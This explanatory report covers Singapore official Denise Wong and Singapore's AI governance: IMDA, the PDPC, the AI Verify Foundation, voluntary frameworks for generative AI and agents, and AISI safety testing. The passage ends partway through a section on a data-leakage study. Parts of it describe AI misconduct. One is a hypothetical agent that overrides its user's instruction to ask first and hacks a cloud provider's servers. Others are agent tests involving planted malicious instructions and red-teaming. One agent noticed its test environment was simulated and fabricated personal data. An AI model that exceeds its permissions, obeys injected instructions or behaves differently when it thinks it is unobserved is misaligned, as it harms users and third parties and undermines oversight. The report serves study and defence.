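# Denise Wong and AI Governance in Singapore: IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and AI Safety Testing

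## Who is Denise Wong, and what is she responsible for?

Denise Wong is a senior Singapore government official who works on data protection and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She is Assistant Chief Executive for the Data Innovation and Protection Group at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media sectors. Since 1 April 2026 she has also been Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the Personal Data Protection Act, the law on how private organisations in Singapore handle personal data. A speaker biography from before that date lists her as Co-Director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), which tests AI systems and studies their risks.

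Wong's legal powers come from her post as Commissioner. According to the PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026), she oversees all of the Commission's regulatory and enforcement decisions, leads its strategy, advises the Government on data protection and represents it abroad on the subject. Her IMDA post is mostly a policy job, covering data and AI governance in Singapore and the growth of an industry around it. Singapore has no general AI law, so her AI work consists largely of voluntary guidance for companies. The main examples are a 2024 framework for generative AI (models that learn from very large collections of examples to produce text, images, speech or other content) and a 2026 framework for AI agents, which plan and take actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions.

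The two posts overlap when a company uses personal data in an AI system. In mid-2026 the PDPC consulted the public for a month on guidelines for this use. Lee (2026), in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, called the guidelines one of Wong's key priorities as the PDPC's fifth commissioner. Under the proposal, a company that trains a generative model on customers' data should tell them so in a specific notice, such as a pop-up or a dedicated web page, rather than rely on a general privacy notice that mentions "new product development". For instance, a firm building a text-to-speech feature would tell users that it will train the model on their voice recordings, and explain why the recordings help and how to opt out. The consultation closed on 1 July, and the PDPC had issued guidelines on the subject by 20 July, according to Singapore Business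 Review's *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (2026).

The word "mandatory" in Lee's headline could mislead, because advisory guidelines of this kind explain how the Commission interprets the Act and do not create new law. The duties already in the Act are binding, and a company that ignores the guidelines risks having its own interpretation of those duties rejected in an investigation.

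Much of the Commission's work has little to do with AI. According to CNA's *No clear link between recent data breaches* (2026), the Commission saw no clear link between a series of data breaches, and in November 2026 it was advising organisations to patch vulnerabilities, protect their credentials, and encrypt sensitive data or store it offline.

### IMDA and the PDPC

IMDA is a statutory board, a public body with its own founding Act that answers to a ministry, in this case the Ministry of Digital Development and Information under minister Josephine Teo. It regulates telecoms, media and social media companies, and is also responsible for growing those sectors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes IMDA as fostering growth "in concert with progressive regulations" and developing local talent and digital infrastructure.

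The Personal Data Protection Act designates IMDA as the PDPC, so the two are legally the same body, although the PDPC looks like a separate regulator. This explains why IMDA announced Wong's PDPC appointment and why she could keep her IMDA post.

Wong's own portfolio also combines promoting industry with regulating it, and her group's title includes both "innovation" and "protection". According to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Denise Wong*, her work at IMDA includes promoting industry's adoption of AI and data analytics. So the official who decides whether a company has misused personal data also encourages companies to do more with data. Wong acknowledged this tension in an interview with Roy Choudhury (2024), *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, describing her field as one "where we balance economic opportunities with public safety and trust". The arrangement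 has a practical benefit, since whoever drafts AI guidance also sees what goes wrong in enforcement cases. But it leaves Singapore without an independent, European-style data protection authority that has no stake in the growth of the industry it regulates.

### From the courts to data protection

Wong worked as a lawyer before moving into technology policy. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Denise Wong*, she began at the Supreme Court of Singapore as a Justices' Law Clerk (a researcher for the judges) and an Assistant Registrar (a junior judicial officer). She then became a State Counsel in the Civil Division of the Attorney-General's Chambers, the office of the Government's lawyers.

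Wong joined IMDA on 1 September 2021 as Cluster Director for Strategic Policy and Operations, and her first large task there was online safety. She led the team that brought legislative amendments on social media harms through Parliament. These appear to be the Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2022 and which lets IMDA order platforms to block the worst content for users in Singapore. Afterwards she set up the Online Communications Office to regulate social media platforms, and she oversaw the teams that deal with online misinformation and with scams over the telecom networks.

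On 1 July 2023 she became Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC, responsible for administering and enforcing the Act. The PDPC credits her with an "instrumental" part in turning the Data Protection Trustmark, a certification for organisations that handle data well, into a national standard during this period. It also credits her with the same part in the use of regulatory sandboxes, where businesses try out new technology under the regulator's supervision, for privacy-enhancing technologies, which draw results from data without exposing the data itself. The PDPC also joined the Global Privacy Assembly, chaired the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities forum, and contributed to work linking the model data-transfer contracts of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to European and Ibero-American partners. This account comes from her employer's announcement of her promotion, which does not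 separate her work from her staff's.

She rose to Commissioner on 1 April 2026. The press still described her in that post in July.

### The AI Verify Foundation

Wong is often mentioned alongside the AI Verify Foundation, and her connection with it is easy to overstate. The Foundation works on AI assurance, which means testing and checking an AI system so that other people have reason to trust it. A third party often does the testing, as when a specialist firm tested a Singapore hospital's chatbot for junior doctors.

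The AI Verify Foundation is named after AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA and the PDPC launched as a pilot in May 2022. At the time, Wong was working on online safety, and Yeong Zee Kin held her current IMDA post. IMDA set up the Foundation on 7 June 2023 to bring in outside developers and turn the toolkit into an open-source project. According to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), testing technologies were still immature and the agency needed expertise from companies and researchers to improve them. Wong joined the PDPC as Deputy Commissioner a little over three weeks after the Foundation's launch.

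The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company wholly owned by IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Companies join as premier or general members. The seven founding premier members were IMDA, Aicadium (the AI centre of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. More than 60 general members joined at the start, including Adobe, the bank DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines.

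The AI Verify Foundation now has nine premier members, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Amazon Web Services, Dell and the testing firm Resaro have joined the tier, and Aicadium has left it. Aicadium still appears in the foundation's *What our general members say*, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, the insurer AIA, the state research agency A*STAR and many firms that sell AI testing or compliance services.

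Premier members of the AI Verify Foundation each have a seat and one vote on its governing committee. Under the Foundation's membership charter, the committee gives guidance on strategy and membership, promotes the Foundation, and sets the direction of its product development. The charter does not list budgets or the choice of executives among the committee's functions. Decisions at a meeting need a majority vote, and two-thirds of the premier members' representatives must be present. With nine premier members, the quorum is six, so four votes can pass a decision and six can amend the charter. The premier members elect the chair, who breaks ties and may appoint further representatives to attend without a vote.

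On paper, the companies could outvote IMDA by eight to one, but a footnote to the charter makes this much less significant. Premier and general members have only the rights in their membership contracts, while IMDA has the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to members of a company of this type. The Government therefore keeps control of the company, though large technology firms can steer the toolkit through the committee.

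That influence still matters because several premier members have a commercial interest in the results. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models or access to them. Resaro has a more direct stake, because the Foundation began a programme in 2026 to accredit firms that test AI, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists Resaro among the firms that had shown interest. Resaro therefore had a vote on the Foundation's direction while being a possible applicant for its accreditation. The Foundation may well keep these roles separate, but outsiders have little means of checking because the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

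Wong's colleagues hold the documented offices in the Foundation. Ong Chen Hui, who heads IMDA's separate Business and Technology Group, is its Chair, according to her biography in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*. The title could refer to the board of directors or to the governing committee. The biography also credits her with developing AI Verify and Project Moonshot, the Foundation's later toolkit for testing large language models (the text-producing models behind chatbots). This probably means she directed the work, since she writes in SUTD's *Dr Ong Chen Hui* that she leads the engineering teams that build products such as AI Verify.

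At least two people have served as Executive Director, the role responsible for day-to-day management. In April 2025 it was Shameek Kundu, a former Group Chief Data Officer of Standard Chartered Bank who had since worked for an AI testing start-up, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Shameek Kundu* (2025). By May 2026 it was Lee Wan Sie. The Singapore FinTech Festival's *Lee Wan Sie* also lists her as IMDA's Cluster Director for AI Governance and Safety, a job that includes developing AI regulatory policy.

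Wong has no documented office in the Foundation. Her official biographies mention none, the charter names no office-holders, and there is no public record of whether she sits on the company's board. She spoke at the Foundation's events in May 2026 under her IMDA title, on the need for testers, companies, researchers and policymakers to turn test results into practical standards. Her connection to the Foundation is through IMDA, which owns it. She oversees AI governance policy at IMDA, the field in which Lee Wan Sie holds her IMDA post. Her group has also published jointly with the Foundation. In the interview with Roy Choudhury, she named the generative AI framework, which IMDA and the Foundation issued together, as her most impactful project of 2024. She also spoke there of working with industry "to drive the AI Verify Foundation", using "we" to mean IMDA.

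### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

Wong does have a title of her own at the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI), a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre. The Centre is a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University that the Government designated as the country's AI safety institute. IMDA has overall responsibility on the Government's side. According to the institute, IMDA develops baseline policy and handles relations with other countries' institutes and agencies, the Centre leads research and development, and the two drive the technical work together.

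IMDA is not at arm's length from its partner, the Centre. It funds the Centre jointly with the National Research Foundation, through a S$50 million grant that started in October 2022. The Centre's remit extends beyond AI safety to helping universities and companies develop technologies for sharing data safely, and to training 100 researchers in digital trust.

The institute tests how AI systems behave in different languages and cultures and how agents handle sensitive data, often jointly with its counterparts in Japan, Canada and South Korea. It also studies how AI affects people, including emotional dependence on AI and the habit of letting it think for them.

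As co-director, Wong works with the Digital Trust Centre and oversees the institute's priority work in policy, engineering and research, according to her Asia Tech x Singapore biography. That covers technical projects as well as IMDA's share of the work, in diplomacy and policy. The biography does not credit her with running any particular experiment. It still lists her as Deputy Commissioner, so it predates April 2026. The announcement of her promotion confirmed that she would keep her IMDA post but did not mention the institute.

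### Roles abroad

The same biography lists Wong as Co-Chair of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes AI in line with the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's profile of her, *Denise Wong*, includes a February 2024 post introducing an expert group on AI, data and privacy among her publications, but lists no position for her in that group. She told Roy Choudhury in 2024 that Singapore was helping to set up an ASEAN working group on AI governance, after the region's digital ministers had endorsed a common guide.

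Singapore hosted its best-known international meeting on AI safety in April 2025, with researchers including Americans and Chinese. The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts technical safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are in use. It is a research agenda and binds no government. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Denise Wong* (2025) lists her as a contributor to the conference, under her IMDA and PDPC titles, without describing her contribution.

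## What do Singapore's frameworks for generative AI and AI agents ask of companies?

Singapore's frameworks for generative AI and AI agents recommend that companies decide in advance who is responsible for each part of an AI system, test the system, tell users about its limits and keep people in control of it. Both frameworks are voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring them, but contract law, the Personal Data Protection Act and the rules of its industry still apply.

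### The Generative AI Framework

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. The framework covered "traditional" AI, which makes predictions from past data, as a credit-scoring model does. Generative AI brought new problems, such as false statements that a model presents as fact (hallucinations) and disputes over copyrighted training material. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation therefore drafted a separate framework and took comments from 16 January to 15 March 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore expands its AI governance approach to include generative AI* (2024). They published the final version on 30 May, according to WongPartnership's *The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024).

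The draft already had nine "dimensions", or areas of concern, according to the AI Verify Foundation's web page on the framework, and the consultation did not change that structure. More than 60 organisations gave feedback, including OpenAI, Google, the Motion Picture Association and the US Department of Commerce. In response, IMDA and the Foundation promised more detailed guidelines to give companies greater certainty. Companies needed them because many of the recommendations concern governments or whole industries, so the framework gives individual firms less of a checklist than its nine headings suggest.

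### Accountability between companies

The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) starts with accountability, because several companies are usually involved in bringing a model to its users. A model developer trains the model, an application deployer offers a product built on it, and a cloud provider often supplies the computers. IMDA and the Foundation propose that each company should be responsible for what it controls. They borrow the idea from cloud computing, where providers set out which security measures they handle and which they leave to their customers. They propose that model developers lead a similar division of responsibility for AI, since developers know most about their models.

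The right division of responsibility depends on the type of model. A deployer has more control over an "open-weights" model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, than over one it can reach only through the developer's service. Deployers of open-weights models should therefore download them from reputable platforms, to reduce the risk of getting one that someone has tampered with.

The framework does not set out the division itself, and according to a footnote, the details "will need to be worked out gradually". It also treats the firm that builds an application and the firm that offers it to the public as one party, which leaves a gap when a company buys its chatbot from a vendor.

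IMDA and the Foundation suggest three remedies for harm that nobody planned for. Developers could promise to cover certain losses, as Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already done for some copyright claims. Governments could update the law so that injured users can prove their case more easily. No-fault insurance, which pays the victim regardless of who is to blame, could cover the remaining harm, though the framework says only that this idea deserves further study.

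### Disclosure and incident reporting

Under the dimension on trusted development and deployment, developers and deployers should adopt common safety practices, evaluate their systems and publish the results in a standard form. IMDA and the Foundation compare this disclosure to a food label. It would cover training data sources, training infrastructure, test results, safety measures, known risks, intended use and the treatment of users' data. A standard format would let a company compare models before choosing one.

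Developers may withhold details to protect trade secrets or to keep bad actors from exploiting the system. The framework leaves the industry to agree on a minimum level of disclosure, with help from governments or third parties if necessary. Governments should receive more information than the public about models that could affect national security or society at large, but the framework sets no threshold for such models.

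AI developers should open channels for outside researchers to report safety problems before an incident occurs. Software companies often invite researchers to look for flaws in this way, and then have a fixed period, typically 90 days, to repair a flaw before it becomes public. After an incident, a company needs an internal process for reporting and fixing it, and may need to notify the public or the government if the harm is serious enough.

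The framework does not define which incidents are serious enough to report. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, but adopts neither that deadline nor the Act's definition of a serious incident. A company could therefore follow the advice in good faith and still not know which incidents to report, or to whom.

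### The other six dimensions

On data, IMDA and the Foundation ask developers to check the quality of their datasets, and policymakers to explain how privacy law applies to AI training. The PDPC gave such an explanation in its July 2026 guidelines on personal data, after hearing from 40 organisations, according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?*. On copyright, the framework does not favour either owners who want payment or those who argue that training does not infringe. It asks governments to keep the two groups talking.

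Companies should supplement their own testing with independent testing, and industry bodies and governments should build a pool of qualified testers. Developers should consider attacks at every stage of a system's life. They also need new tools, such as filters for malicious prompts and forensic methods for finding harmful code hidden inside a model.

Content provenance is information about where a picture, video or recording came from. A developer can embed an invisible watermark in AI-generated content, or attach a cryptographically protected record of its origin and later edits. In 2024, only the company that inserted a watermark could read it, and people could strip out provenance records. So the framework asks policymakers to work with publishers and social media platforms on displaying provenance information, and to help standardise which kinds of edit need a label.

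Safety research and AI for the public good fall mostly to governments. They should cooperate on research into keeping models in line with human intentions, most of which AI companies now conduct. They should also widen access to AI, use it in public services, retrain workers and work with industry to limit AI's use of energy and water.

### A bank's chatbot gives a harmful answer

Suppose a Singapore bank builds a customer chatbot on another company's model and runs it on a third company's cloud. A customer who is short of money asks whether she can skip a loan repayment. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can skip one a year without charge, and she ends up with a late fee and a damaged credit record.

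Under the Generative AI Framework, the model developer should have tested the model for factual accuracy and disclosed that it sometimes invents facts. The bank should have assessed the risks of this use and tested the chatbot on questions about its own loans. It could also have used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up trusted documents, such as the bank's loan terms, before it answers. The cloud provider, which has the least to do with a wrong answer about loans, should have secured its infrastructure and told the bank which protections it did not supply.

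Once the customer complains, the bank should investigate, correct the chatbot and consider whether others received the same answer. If the model is the cause, the bank can report it through the developer's channel for safety problems, and the developer should fix it.

The framework does not settle who should compensate her. Her most obvious claim is against the bank, because she has a contract with it, although the bank may rely on a disclaimer. The bank may have a claim against the developer, depending on their contract, but she ordinarily cannot enforce that contract because she is not a party to it. Some developers offer indemnities for copyright claims, but those would not cover bad financial information.

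### What the Agentic AI Framework adds

The chatbot's mistake hurts the customer only because she acts on it, but if the bank lets the system reschedule repayments itself, a mistake takes effect at once. IMDA wrote the Agentic AI Framework for systems that can act like this. Josephine Teo, the minister, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

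IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four-part advice is more definite than that of the 2024 framework, which has a broader audience.

To limit risks in advance, an organisation should first ask whether the task suits an agent, since a program with fixed rules may do it better. The potential damage depends partly on whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Errors become more likely as the task gets more complex and the agent has more freedom to plan its own steps.

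The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions because an agent may not follow instructions, so the organisation should block access to any tool the agent should not use. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent. Users should not be able to grant an agent powers that they do not have themselves.

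The software company Dayos applied this approach to its internal IT requests. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Banks have been more cautious in the published cases. At Bank of Singapore, owned by OCBC, agents read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth, but people check the work and make every decision.

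**Meaningful human accountability.** The organisation should divide responsibility among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and set out its suppliers' obligations in contracts. People should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as making a payment or deleting data.

Human approval does little good if the reviewer isn't paying attention, so IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a time. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, since very few rejections or very quick replies may mean they are approving without reading. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the action by default.

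**Technical controls.** Before releasing an agent, organisations should test the steps it takes as well as its final answers. They should then release it gradually, log what it does and set alerts for suspicious behaviour. GovTech, the Government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

**End-user responsibility.** Companies should tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which person to contact when it fails. They should also train employees who use agents in their work. IMDA is concerned that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over the tasks beginners learn from, leaving nobody able to do the work if the agent breaks down.

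More than 60 companies gave feedback on the January version. In response, IMDA used version 1.5 to distinguish firms that provide platforms for building agents from firms that build the agents, which narrows the gap in how the 2024 framework assigns responsibility. It also added risks that arise when several agents interact. For example, one agent may offer refunds to settle complaints while another blocks them to protect revenue, and pricing agents at rival firms may gradually raise prices without being told to collude.

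A new case study applies the four parts to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises against using it unmodified in critical systems or installing it on devices that hold sensitive data.

Most of the case studies are companies' accounts of their own practice, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of how well it works. IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether the risk remaining after these measures is tolerable, so two banks could follow the same framework and reach opposite decisions about letting an agent move customers' money.

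### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Wong's role is clearest in the work on liability. She, Alexander Woon of the Singapore University of Social Sciences and Cheryl Seah of the law firm Drew & Napier co-chaired a group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including members from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DBS. IMDA issued the group's discussion paper on 20 May 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026). The paper makes no policy recommendations, and its contents do not represent the positions of the members' institutions.

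IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases, mainly through contract and negligence. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a loss that the failure caused and that was not too remote. Causation is hard to prove when the fault could lie in the model, the tools, the agent's design or the user's instructions, and when the evidence belongs to the companies involved.

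Foreseeability is also hard to establish, because agents sometimes do things nobody expected. One answer is that the law generally requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A bank that lets an agent reschedule loans can foresee that customers might lose money, even if it cannot foresee the particular error. This argument weakens as agents become more general and can cause more types of harm.

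The group applied the law to a hypothetical case. Alice has told her personal agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive. She asks it to book a popular class at midnight, but the document with her details is unavailable because a cloud provider is doing maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the provider's servers, causing further disruption and exposing other people's files.

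If every company involved took reasonable care, a negligence claim could fail and the victims would bear their own losses. Strict liability would avoid this by making one or more companies pay without proof of fault. Some members favoured it because victims would not have to work out what went wrong in a complex system. Others objected that it would expose companies to open-ended claims and treat careful developers the same as careless ones. The group also discussed compromises, such as applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or capping the amount companies would pay.

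Singapore's product liability rules currently cover narrow categories of goods and do not cover losses from AI. The EU's revised rules will cover defective AI systems placed on its market after 9 December 2026.

In DPEX Network's interview *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026), Wong said that earlier chatbots mostly answered questions, whereas agents act and make decisions for people. Regulators therefore have to work out how to assess and limit the risks and how to explain them to users. She was enthusiastic about the productivity gains, and said that the liability paper had raised many questions, including some about data protection that still needed answers. She spoke in general terms; the detailed reasons why agents strain the law come from the working group's paper, which does not attribute its arguments to individual members.

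### Chatbot information cards

In July 2026, IMDA moved from general advice to a specific disclosure, a voluntary "info card" for chatbots. Teo launched it at the Singapore Data Festival and compared it to a medicine label, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). The card describes the finished chatbot for the people who use it, whereas the 2024 "food label" described a model, largely for the companies that build on it.

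The card answers four questions: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how safe and reliable it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* drew these questions from interviews with local users. The deployer should give at least one concrete statement under each, such as a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before making important decisions. A general claim like "We take safety seriously" is not enough. The deployer should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot, and keep the card easy to find afterwards.

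The 2024 framework left vague who should inform the public. The guidelines give the deployer the main responsibility, while the model's developer should supply it with relevant information. In the loan example, the bank would publish the card, which might state that the chatbot can explain loan products but can get the terms wrong, and that customers should confirm any change to a repayment with staff. The bank would not have to vouch for the developer's internal safety tests, which it cannot verify.

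IMDA wants users to be able to compare chatbots, but the card's flexible format will make this difficult. Beyond the minimum, deployers choose what to disclose, and they may describe how well their safeguards work without giving test scores. The card also doesn't determine who pays when a customer relies on a wrong answer.

Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC and Singapore Airlines were among the companies planning to introduce cards within 12 months of the launch, according to Singapore Law Watch. Asked in Parliament about making disclosure mandatory for sensitive uses such as healthcare and services for children, MDDI called the guidelines a voluntary baseline. It said further action on specific risks would depend on how companies deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and how well existing measures work.

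## How does Singapore test AI systems, and what have the tests found?

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation give companies free testing tools and match them with outside testers, while the Singapore AISI runs its own experiments, usually with institutes in other countries. The experiments found that AI agents often mishandle sensitive data even when they finish a task correctly, and that AI models grade other AI models unreliably unless the questions are narrow and factual.

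### AI Verify

IMDA designed AI Verify for conventional models that classify or predict, such as one that scores loan applicants. It combines process checks with technical tests. For the process checks, a company answers questions about eleven principles, including transparency, safety and human oversight, and attaches documents as evidence. A lender might show who reviews the model's rejections and how applicants can challenge them.

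The technical tests measure the model's fairness, robustness and explainability. To test a loan model for fairness, the software compares its error rates for different groups, for example how often it rejects men and women who would have repaid. To test robustness, it alters the input data slightly and checks whether the model still gets the answers right. The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income, influenced the predictions. The software then compiles the results into a report. The company runs the tests on its own computers, so it does not have to hand over its model or data.

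A report shows how one version of a model performed on the data the company chose. IMDA sets no pass mark, and a report does not certify that a system is safe or unbiased. If a lender's test data includes few elderly applicants, its report will show little about how the model treats them, even if the scores are good. The company also does the process checks itself unless it asks an outsider to do them.

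IMDA later extended AI Verify to generative AI. It has also mapped AI Verify to three frameworks that companies meet abroad, by pairing its checks with the matching parts of each one:

- the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, which auditors can certify;
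- the G7's reporting framework, under which AI developers publish answers about how they manage risk.

Wong says these mappings lower compliance costs. A company that has documented its human oversight for AI Verify can reuse that evidence for a US customer who asks about NIST's framework. The savings apply only where the frameworks overlap, and an AI Verify report does not replace an ISO audit.

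### Project Moonshot

Fairness and accuracy are harder to measure in a chatbot because it can word a good answer in many ways. Project Moonshot, the Foundation's toolkit for language models, therefore relies on benchmarks and red-teaming.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. The tester connects Moonshot to a model or application and picks the benchmarks. The software sends the prompts, collects the answers and scores them. It can score multiple-choice answers against a key, but it often needs a second language model to judge free text. Because the prompts stay the same, a company can compare two models or check whether an update made its chatbot worse.

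In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke failures. A person can type prompts into Moonshot and adjust them after seeing the replies, or a program can generate variations. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but the number of failures found depends on the testers' skill and effort, so it is a poor basis for ranking models. A clean result from either method shows only that those attempts did not produce a failure.

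In November and December 2024, IMDA ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Participants used English and regional languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account by the organisers, describes how the exercise provided data for new benchmarks.

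### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A bank or hospital needs to know whether its own application works. Benchmarking the underlying model isn't enough to show this, because the application also depends on the organisation's documents, databases and staff, any of which can introduce errors. In February 2025, IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how companies could test whole applications.

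They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and deployed it. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries. Their applications included an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and a bank's internal chatbot. Twelve of the 17 applications served internal users, and twelve kept a person involved in the work.

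Deciding what to test was difficult. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and content safety. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content safety of applications that outsiders would use. Most built test data for their own application, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual situations.

One such test examined an application at Changi General Hospital that extracts facts from colonoscopy reports and applies US guidelines to recommend follow-up. The main risk is that a missed or invented fact leads to the wrong follow-up for a patient. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the testers used historical reports for which specialists had supplied the correct answers. They compared the extracted facts with the specialists' facts, and then compared the final recommendations.

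Scoring the two steps separately shows where an error comes from. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the application has misapplied the guidelines. The application could also miss a fact and still reach the right recommendation by luck, which a test of the final answer alone would count as a success. The pilot's report recommends checking intermediate steps for this reason, and describes this as necessary for agents.

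Its other recommendations are to choose risks that matter in context, to expect to create test data, and to use AI judges with caution. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. At the hospital, for instance, only specialists could supply the correct answers. In EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, Shameek Kundu, then the Foundation's Executive Director, explained that human experts were needed because the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". Relying on experts makes good testing expensive, and the report acknowledges that human review alone will not scale.

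The pilot was designed to collect testing practices, and its participants were organisations willing to let an outsider test their product. It is therefore good evidence of how to test an application but weak evidence of how reliable such applications are in general.

### The Starter Kit, the Sandbox and accreditation

IMDA turned the lessons into a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The May 2025 consultation version covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Someone using it to test the bank's loan chatbot from the earlier example would ask questions answered in the loan terms, try to draw out offensive replies, request another customer's details, and try to make the chatbot ignore its instructions.

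The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, continued to match deployers with testers and also accepts AI agents. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the first members of the next cohort had already joined when the pilot's findings came out.

Participants also asked for common standards and an accreditation scheme. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX wanted results from different tools and vendors to be comparable. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, which has a vote on the Foundation's governing committee, argued that accrediting vendors and their methods would help ensure consistency. The Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026, according to its recap of that month's events. Accreditation could show customers that a tester is competent, but a competent tester can still miss a fault, and a good report from an accredited tester would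 not make the application accredited.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The Singapore AISI's own experiments mostly concern models rather than particular companies' products. The largest are joint exercises with an international network of government institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one, in which Singapore tested two open-weights models in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results tended to be slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where the English results were worse. Safeguards against attempts to trick the models were the weakest.

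The next exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on two models that worked as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave the agents simulated tools, such as email and file search, and used three kinds of task:

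- a harmful request, which the agent should refuse;
- a harmless request where a file or website contains a malicious instruction, which the agent should ignore;
- a harmless request with a hidden risk, such as sending information to "Maria" when there are two Marias.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The larger model did best in English, but neither showed a consistent pattern across languages.

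These figures are lower than the chatbot results, but not every failure involved dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and errors in translating the tools caused some failures. A difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore treat the scores as secondary to what they learned about designing such tests.

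Some agents noticed that the test environment was simulated. One created false personal data for an official application while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. Its behaviour is hard to interpret because it might have refused if it had thought the application was real.

Singapore strongly influenced how the exercise measured safety, because it ran the main tests on Moonshot and wrote the annotation guides. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks but has no documented role in running any of the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that contributing tasks or languages does not give a country the means to test AI independently. They point out that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that no Indian institute took part, but they do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

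### Data leaks in routine tasks

Singapore and South Korea then ran a study with more realistic tools and no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, scheduling meetings and booking flights. Each country's institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each agent, making 720 runs in total.

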